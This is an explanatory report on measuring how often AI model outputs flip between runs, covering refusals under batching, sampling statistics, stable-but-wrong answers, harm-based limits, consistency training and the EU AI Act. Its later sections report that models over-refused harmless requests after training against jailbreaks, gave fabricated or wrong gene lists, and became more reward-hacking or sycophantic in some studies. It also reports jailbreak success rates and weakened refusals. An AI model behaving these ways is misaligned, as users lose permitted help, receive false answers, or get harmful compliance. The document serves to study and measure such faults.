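Many of these changes only reword a response. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested how often batching changes a decision. The first of its four studies gave three models with 1 to 3 billion parameters the same prompts under different batch conditions, at temperature 0, and compared each model's responses. The prompts included ordinary knowledge and reasoning questions as a control.

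Labelling errors may explain much of the apparent fragility of refusals. Automatic labels changed in 0.51% of the safety comparisons and 0.14% of the control comparisons. Kadadekar then read 63 of the candidate changes and found that only 17 were genuine, a count that depends on a single reviewer. The other 46 were labelling errors, for example where a model had phrased its refusal differently. The corrected safety rate was about 0.16%, close to the uncorrected control rate. A second study, of 15 models, also found no general difference between safety and control prompts.

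Kadadekar also reran 55 comparisons whose labels had changed before. With the standard settings of vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, 22 labels changed again. With vLLM's batch-invariant setting, none of the labels or text changed. This is strong evidence that batching caused the changes on that system. But 22 out of 55 isn't a general flip rate, because all 55 were chosen for having flipped before, and some of the 22 may again be reworded refusals.

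Across the 15 models, the share of safety prompts whose label changed ranged from 0% to 2.39%. Models whose text changed more under batching also tended to change their refusals more (a correlation of 0.91). Comparing the text of batched and unbatched responses is therefore an easy first check that needs no judge.

Flips caused by batching don't come from the model itself, but users still experience them. To estimate what users will see, testers should keep the real service's batching. To find the cause of a flip, they can rerun the case with a batch-invariant setting. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes such a setting in SGLang, another program for running models. Customers of a commercial model usually can't choose this setting, but they can spread their runs over busy and quiet hours.

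*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that the number and type of graphics processors can also change responses at temperature 0. It recommends several runs at a higher temperature where the budget allows. An agent's results also depend on the computer it works on. When Anthropic gave coding agents five times as much memory, their success rate on 227 software problems rose by 1.54 percentage points.

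### What N runs can show

Even with a perfect judge and a perfectly controlled server, the any-flip share depends on the number of runs. The middle column of the table shows how often a prompt with a 5% failure rate produces at least one flip. The last column shows the highest failure rate consistent with seeing no failures, at 95% confidence.

| Runs | Chance of a flip at a 5% failure rate | Upper limit after no failures |
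|---|---|---|
| 3 | 14% | 63% |
| 5 | 23% | 45% |
| 20 | 64% | 14% |
| 100 | 99% | 3% |
| 300 | Almost 100% | 1% |

The pairwise flip probability of this prompt is 9.5% for any number of runs. If *k* of *N* responses to a prompt are failures, the estimate is

$$\hat F=\frac{2k(N-k)}{N(N-1)}.$$

One failure in 20 runs gives 10%. Averaging this figure over the prompts makes tests with different numbers of runs comparable.

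A model that fails 14% of the time has a 0.86²⁰, or about 5%, chance of refusing 20 times in a row, so 20 refusals out of 20 can't rule out a failure rate just below 14%. After *N* runs without a failure, where *N* is at least 20, the upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/*N*, so showing that the rate on one prompt is below 1% takes about 300 runs without a failure.

Larsen recommends at least three runs per prompt for benchmarks. For Llama 3.1 8B, the majority label of three runs matched the majority label of all 20 runs for 95.1% of prompts, compared with 92.5% for a single run. Three runs are usually enough to find a prompt's most common label, but not to find rare failures. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has an 86% chance of passing all three runs.

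### Intervals by prompt

Repeated runs of one prompt are not independent evidence about other prompts. Suppose a model always fails on the same 5 of 100 prompts and never on the rest, and the tester runs each prompt 20 times. Treating the 2,000 responses as independent gives a standard error of 0.5 percentage points for the failure rate, while treating the 100 prompts as the independent units gives 2.2 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives formulas for such *clustered* standard errors. They can be more than three times the usual ones, according to *evalci* (2026), which presents software for calculating them.

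The bootstrap that Riley and Collins used on patients can also give an interval for the flip probability, with little mathematics. The tester resamples prompts instead of patients, keeping all the runs of each prompt together, and calculates the flip probability for each of a few thousand samples. The interval is the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

This bootstrap doesn't work when there are no failures, because every new sample also has none and the interval is zero to zero. Standard intervals based on the normal distribution have the same fault, and Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against them for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. The table's upper limits still work if the tester counts prompts instead of runs. If 100 randomly chosen prompts produce no failures, up to 3% of similar prompts could still fail every time, however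 often the tester ran each one.

The right interval also depends on which questions the result is meant to cover. *New Report* (2026), from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes performance on a fixed set of questions from performance on the wider population of similar questions. A hospital that will only use 50 fixed prompts needs an interval that covers variation between runs, while a chatbot developer needs one that also covers variation from the choice of prompts.

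Evaluators should calculate the variation between runs for each prompt, then average it across prompts. Comparing the overall scores of a few complete runs gives a much less precise estimate. In a simulation by Wang with 100 questions and five runs, the variance of that estimate was about 500 times as large.

### More prompts or more runs

For an average failure rate, new prompts are the better use of a fixed number of runs. With *T* runs in total and *K* runs of each prompt, the earlier formula for the variance of the average score becomes

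$$\frac{K\,\mathrm{Var}(p)+\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{T}.$$

This is lowest when *K* is 1, as *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) points out for a similar estimate. The data in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) also support this. Differences between items made up about 80% of the variance, so the paper's planning method added new wordings only after it had used all the items.

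This assumes that new prompts are free. If writing and checking a prompt costs *c* times as much as one run, the best number of runs per prompt is about

$$K=\sqrt{c\,\frac{\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{\mathrm{Var}(p)}}.$$

In the test of long professional tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a variance of 0.040 within tasks and 0.143 between them. With those variances, it would be worth running each prompt about four times if a new prompt costs as much as 50 runs.

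Other aims need more repetition:

| Aim | Runs |
|---|---|
| Estimate the average failure rate | One run of as many prompts as possible, if prompts are cheap |
| Estimate the average pairwise flip probability | At least two runs of each of many prompts |
| Show that one serious prompt fails less often than a rate *r* | About 3/*r* runs of that prompt, all without failure |

A tester who doesn't yet know which prompts are unstable can work in two steps. *Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) proposes running every question a few times, then adding runs in proportion to how much the answers varied. In safety tests, this rule can miss rare failures because a prompt whose first answers all agree gets no further runs. A prompt that fails 5% of the time has a 77% chance of passing all five of its first five runs. The most dangerous prompts should therefore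 get a fixed minimum number of runs, whatever the first step shows.

### What to report

1. The settings: the model version, temperature, system prompt, amount of reasoning, route and dates. For a model on the tester's own machines, add the software, hardware, number format and batch size. Larsen's paper lists most of these, down to the batch size of 32.
2. The number of prompts, how the tester chose them, and *N*, the number of runs of each.
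3. The average failure rate and the pairwise flip probability, with a separate figure for changes between refusal and full compliance. An any-flip share is useful only alongside *N*.
4. A 95% interval calculated by prompt, with a note of what it covers. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) recommends stating whether an interval reflects the choice of test cases, repeated runs of the judge, the human-labelled sample or a combination.
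5. The judge's version and temperature, how often it disagrees with itself about the same text, its error rates for each tested model, and the size of the human-labelled sample behind them.
6. The number of responses with each label for every prompt, so that readers can recalculate the other figures.

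## Judging the result and acting on it

A model can score extremely well on stability either because it responds only to relevant evidence or because it hardly responds to anything, so a good score needs a second check before anyone relies on it.

### Constant or merely smooth

In CAREBench, the benchmark of hospital predictions, the version of GPT-2 that first predicts the patient's next records usually gave the steadiest scores. Keoliya and colleagues report that its scores changed by only about 0.0001 per hour on three of the six tasks. At that rate, a score would move by about 0.0006 over the six-hour window they used to test predictions of transfer to intensive care.

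The model's AUROC on this task was 0.86, so it was not giving everyone the same score, which would produce an AUROC of 0.5. Its alerts also switched on or off once per patient on average, which is hard to reconcile with scores that barely move. Perhaps nearly all the scores were extremely close to the threshold of 0.5, or perhaps they jumped between readings more than ten minutes apart, which the local rate leaves out. The median patient in this task had only four sets of vital signs, so long gaps were probably common.

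A high AUROC doesn't show that a score changes with the patient's condition. A model that used only the patient's age and state on arrival could rank patients well without ever updating its scores. A tester can check for this by adding an abnormal laboratory result to a recorded case and seeing whether the score changes.

| Model | AUROC | Score after the abnormal result |
|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone the same score | 0.5 | Stays the same |
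| Uses only data from arrival | Can be high | Stays the same |
| Smooths its scores heavily | Can be high | Rises over several updates |
| Responds only to relevant evidence | Can be high | Rises at once |

During a quiet hour, all four models could have a rate of change near zero.

Video models can get good scores by finding nothing. Bagchi, Bao and colleagues (2024), in *ReferEverything*, tested models that mark the part of a video that matches a description, such as "smoke". Their consistency score is the average change, from one frame to the next, in the overlap between the marked region and the true one. Lower is better, and they warn that a model that never marks anything would get a perfect zero. (The printed formula lets increases and decreases cancel out, so the published figures presumably use the size of each change.)

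On videos of processes such as melting and drifting smoke, a model called MUTR scored 2.9 for consistency (lower is better), almost the same as the 2.8 scored by REM, Bagchi and colleagues' own model. But MUTR's average overlap with the true region was 24.1%, compared with 49.0% for REM. Bagchi and colleagues attribute MUTR's good consistency mainly to its many empty masks. On a set of ordinary object videos, where its overlap was 64.8%, MUTR's consistency was worse, at 3.4. Reporting the share of frames with empty masks would expose good consistency scores that come from empty masks.

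### Ten identical wrong answers

*When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026), a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, measured stability and correctness separately. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Claude Opus 4.5 had to select genes from a table of gene statistics for lung tumours and lymph nodes, using rules that an ordinary program can apply exactly. Each model did every task ten times at temperature 0.

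Riasat compared lists with the *Jaccard index*, the number of genes on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Agreement between runs was close to 1.00, the maximum, but agreement with the reference list varied much more.

| Task | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| List genes with an adjusted p-value of at most 0.05 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| List genes with a value above 0.05 and up to 0.10 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.00 |
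| Choose the 20 most promising of 127 borderline genes | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

No gene met the first condition, so the correct answer was an empty list. Claude's score of zero implies that it listed genes anyway. Thirty-five genes met the second condition, and Gemini's score of 0.28 is consistent with listing all 127 borderline genes (35/127). Repeating the runs would not have revealed these clear errors.

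The third task is weaker evidence because the prompt asked the models to consider both the size of a gene's effect and the statistical evidence, but the reference list ranks genes by the statistical evidence alone. GPT-5.2 shared only 5 of its 20 genes with that list, perhaps because it followed the instruction, and Gemini's perfect score may mean that it ignored effect size.

Riasat also treats a change in output between two prompts as sensitivity to wording, but one prompt specified a balance of both criteria and the other put effect size first, so the lists should have differed. Gemini's two lists had an index of only 0.08, while Claude returned the same list both times.

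In another ranking task, Claude named 20 genes per run that were not in the table. Inventing genes is a serious error, but a model that had not received the table properly might do the same, and Riasat reports no check for this. The study shows that a model can give the same wrong answer in all ten runs, but it covers only one dataset, so it doesn't show how often such stable errors occur.

### Four combinations of accuracy and stability

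| | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|
| **Accurate** | Check that judgments change when they should, then use the model. Keep the results as a baseline for the next version. | Find the cases that flip. Refer them to a person or use a majority vote, and compare the remaining flips with a limit. |
| **Inaccurate** | Look for a pattern in the errors. Keep those cases away from the model, or retrain or replace it. More runs won't help. | Fix the accuracy first. Use a vote only for types of case where the model is usually right. |

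The order of the fixes matters in the bottom right cell. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question 40% of the time. Repeated runs give different answers, so the tester can see that something is wrong. If the developer makes the model consistent before correcting it, it may give the wrong answer every time, and repeated runs would no longer reveal the problem.

A model can belong in different cells of the table for different kinds of case. It might be stable and accurate on common illnesses but stable and wrong on a rare one, so the table is more useful when applied to each important group of cases than to the overall average.

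### Setting a limit from the consequences

A single limit would be too strict for some uses and far too lax for others. Larsen's study of refusals, for example, counts a prompt as stable if at least 80% of the responses have the same label. A model that gave out instructions for a weapon in 4 of 20 runs would count as stable, yet a user who tried five times would have a 67% chance of getting them.

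A better limit is based on the harm a flip causes. Suppose a hospital model correctly raises an alert for 1,000 patients a year who need urgent treatment. Sometimes the alert disappears although nothing has changed, and staff delay the treatment. The doctors estimate that one in 50 of these delays causes serious harm, and the hospital will accept at most one such case every two years.

1. One case every two years is 0.5 a year. At one harm per 50 lost alerts, the hospital can accept 25 lost alerts a year.
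2. That is 2.5% of the 1,000 patients.
3. If an alert has to last for five updates before treatment starts, the chance of losing it at any one update must be at most about 0.5%, because 1 − 0.995⁵ is about 2.5%.

Flips in the other direction, which cause needless alerts, do less harm. Suppose 9,000 other patients get ten updates each, and each needless alert takes ten minutes of a nurse's time. If the hospital can spare 300 hours a year, it can accept 1,800 needless alerts in 90,000 updates, or 2%. The hospital needs two limits, and the one for lost alerts is four times as strict.

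To show with 95% confidence that the model meets the stricter limit, the hospital needs to check about 120 randomly chosen patients with genuine alerts and find no lost alerts. If the model fails, the hospital can also change what a flip does, for example by keeping every alert on until a nurse has seen the patient. A score that dips for one update would then no longer delay treatment, though nurses would spend more time on false alerts.

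The doctors' estimate that one in 50 delays causes harm is the least reliable number in this calculation. If the true rate is one in 10, the limit per update falls to about 0.1%. Writing the estimate down at least lets other people challenge it, which they can't do with an unexplained pass mark.

### Remedies and their costs

| Remedy | Effect on random errors | Effect on errors that recur every time | Main cost |
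|---|---|---|---|
| Lower temperature | Fewer where the model is usually right, more where it is usually wrong | None | Less variety in the output |
| Majority vote | The same | None | Several runs per case |
| Referral to a person when runs disagree | Most of them reach a person | None | Several runs and staff time |
| Smoothing of scores | Fewer flips | None | Later alerts |
| Consistency training | Usually fewer flips | Can preserve or spread them | Training, new tests and possibly more refusals |

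Lowering the temperature is the easiest remedy. If an answer is a single token, a temperature near 0 has much the same effect as a vote among very many runs, because the model almost always gives its most probable answer. But lowering the temperature can't remove flips caused by how a server batches requests, and the option isn't available on some recent models.

Referral works well when errors are random. The earlier model B has a 1% chance of failing on any prompt. If an operator runs each case three times and refers it to a person whenever the answers differ, about 3% of cases are referred. Only one case in a million gets three wrong answers and is not referred. At 10,000 cases a day, staff would have about 300 to review. Model A always fails on the same ten prompts in 1,000, so its answers would never differ, the operator would refer no cases, and all its errors would remain.

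Difficult cases are also harder to catch than this average suggests. If a model is right half the time on a case, three runs agree a quarter of the time, and half of those unanimous answers are wrong.

Referring every case with a changed verdict to people can still leave many errors among the other cases. In the legal test by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed its verdict in 10.6% of the 500 cases and agreed with the court in 52.9%. If people had taken over the cases with changed verdicts, Claude would have agreed with the court in at most 59% of the rest. These appeals were unusually difficult, but a company that automated all the stable cases would be relying on a model that does little better than chance.

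### Training a language model to be consistent

*Consistency training* teaches a model to give the same answer to two versions of a prompt. The best-known recent work on it, *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025), tested it against two kinds of misleading text: a user's preference for a wrong answer, and a *jailbreak*, which disguises a harmful request so that the model will grant it.

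In *bias-augmented consistency training* (BCT), the developer records the model's answer to a clean prompt, then adds the misleading text and trains the model to give the recorded answer anyway. *Activation consistency training* (ACT) instead compares the numbers the model computes internally while it reads the two prompts. It penalises the squared difference between these numbers over the text that both prompts share at the end.

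Both methods made models more resistant to users' wrong suggestions without reducing their accuracy on ordinary questions. BCT was much better against jailbreaks, reducing the success rate of one set of attacks on Gemini 2.5 Flash from 67.8% to 2.9%. The table averages two sets of attacks and two sets of harmless requests that look harmful.

| Training of Gemini 2.5 Flash | Attacks that still worked | Harmless requests answered |
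|---|---|---|
| ACT | 38.1% | 88.3% |
| BCT | 5.7% | 75.5% |
| Both | 6.6% | 75.7% |

BCT made the model safer, but it also made the model refuse more harmless requests. The test of harmless requests has fewer than 200 prompts. All of them were chosen because they look dangerous, so the refusal rate would be lower in ordinary use. Irpan and colleagues expect that adding examples of such requests to the training data would reduce these refusals, but they didn't test this.

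Other researchers have since extended the idea. *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack* (2026) applies it to new threats, including attacks in which the attacker writes the start of the model's reply, and long conversations with a frustrated user. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (2026) compares rates instead of single answers, training the model to give the suggested answer about as often with the suggestion as without it.

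### How training can fix a wrong answer in place

Consistency training uses the model's own answer as its target, so its results are only as good as that answer. In their jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues trained only on harmful requests that the model refused when no jailbreak was added. They warn that without such a filter, a developer could make a model consistently unsafe. The penalty that steadied object detectors has a similar weakness, because it rewards a detector for making similar errors each time.

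For example, this can reduce accuracy when users give hints. Suppose a model answers 70% of questions correctly without a hint, 40% when the user suggests a wrong answer and 90% when the user suggests the right one. If the training works perfectly, all three figures become 70%. The model gains 30 percentage points when the hint is wrong and loses 20 when it is right, so its overall accuracy improves only if more than 40% of users' hints are wrong.

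*Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) found this loss in two small models, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, trained with four methods, including BCT, ACT and rate matching. On questions that the models got wrong without a hint, correct hints lost about as much influence as wrong ones.

The training data help explain why. The hint was correct in 239 of the 1,213 training questions. Gemma's recorded answer disagreed with the correct hint in 144 of those 239, and Llama's in 114, so on those questions BCT trained each model to ignore the right answer and repeat its own mistake. When the researchers made the targets depend on whether the hint was right, the training mostly just became less effective.

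The improvement also depended on where the hint appeared. All the training hints came before the question. When Gupta and colleagues put a wrong hint at the end of the prompt, ACT prevented less than a tenth of the errors that such hints caused in the original models. A developer who tests only the training format would miss both problems.

Gemma also seemed more resistant to hints than it was. After rate matching, it answered "D" to 54% of questions without a hint. A model that favours D will often not follow a hint to answer A, B or C, regardless of what it has learned about hints. Comparing how often a model gives each answer before and after training can reveal this bias.

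Training can even make a fault worse. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) deliberately trained open models to misbehave, then applied seven consistency methods. Some of these are close to common practice, since developers already train models on answers selected from the models' own output.

ACT reduced *reward hacking* (exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored) by an average of 55 percentage points, but it increased sycophancy by 19 points. Methods that train a model on its own selected or revised answers reduced reward hacking in 63% of 175 runs, but reduced sycophancy in only 25% of 174 runs.

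Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training suppresses faults that vary from one answer to the next and reinforces those that are already consistent. Their reward-hacking models used many different tricks, while the sycophantic ones followed a fixed pattern of agreement and praise. This explanation fits the results, but others are possible, because the training data also changed the style of the models' answers.

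These results conflict less with Google DeepMind's than they appear to. Irpan and colleagues started with models that usually behaved well on clean prompts, while the models here were already sycophantic and were trained towards their own sycophantic answers. In Llama models that had already received ordinary safety training, the average effect on sycophancy was close to zero. Consistency training is therefore most dangerous when a developer applies it before correcting the sycophancy.

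Refusals also weakened after consistency training. The average score on StrongREJECT, a test of compliance with harmful requests, rose from 0.003 to 0.113, with increases in 489 of 494 runs. Ordinary fine-tuning can also weaken refusals, so consistency may not be the cause, but a developer would have to deal with the weaker refusals either way.

A model can also become consistent by lowering its standards. *Self-CTRL* (2026) trains a model's behaviour to match its stated rules. If the model's stated rule is to refuse a certain kind of request but it complies, training can produce a high consistency score either by making the model refuse or by relaxing the rule.

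Adding a second goal may prevent some of these failures. *Information-Consistent Language Model Recommendations through Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2025) describes training that rewards answers for being informative as well as consistent, and penalises drift toward generic replies. But an informative answer can still be wrong. A developer who uses consistency training should check the target answers first, then test the trained model with correct hints, hints in new places, harmless requests and ordinary questions.

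### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to perform consistently, but it sets no limit on flips. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". According to the explanatory text in the European Commission's *Recital 74*, the right level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art.

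The most natural reading is that accuracy must not decline over time, which is different from giving the same answer on every run. Model B, for example, would have the same accuracy every month despite its random failures. Article 15 also requires high-risk systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which could cover flips. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies shortcomings in the Act's provisions on robustness.

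Developers must state their accuracy measures in the instructions for use, so a developer could include a flip probability there. The Act also requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, which could eventually define "consistently" more precisely.

These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026. According to the National Law Review, the amendment moved the start date for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, education and credit assessment, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI inside products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices, the start date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 15*.

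### Should stability be a condition of release?

The best argument for requiring developers to measure and report instability is that buyers can't see it in an average score and often can't measure it before they sign a contract. Running 100 dangerous prompts 300 times each takes 30,000 runs, which is little work for a developer that serves millions of requests a day. A requirement would also discourage developers from publishing only the results of one lucky run.

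The main argument against a fixed pass mark is that it would reward the wrong changes. A developer could pass by lowering the temperature, refusing every borderline request or training the model to repeat its present answers, and any of these could leave users worse off. A fixed mark could also delay the release of a more accurate model because its judgments flip on a few harmless cases.

A developer also doesn't know what effect every flip will have. The same language model may suggest recipes in one product and sort emergency calls in another, and the hospital example shows that even a flip between the same two answers can need a different limit in each direction. A general pass mark couldn't reflect these differences.

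Publishing test results is easier to justify than setting a pass mark. Developers could publish how many responses to each test prompt received each label, while withholding the text of dangerous prompts. They could also report accuracy and the share of harmless requests refused. Hospitals, banks and other users could then set limits for their own decisions and repeat the test on their own cases.

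A pass mark makes more sense for a short list of requests where one compliant answer can do great harm, such as requests for help with a biological weapon. The harm doesn't depend much on which product the model is part of, and a determined user can ask many times. The limit should apply to the failure rate on each prompt rather than to stability, because a model that complies every time is perfectly stable.
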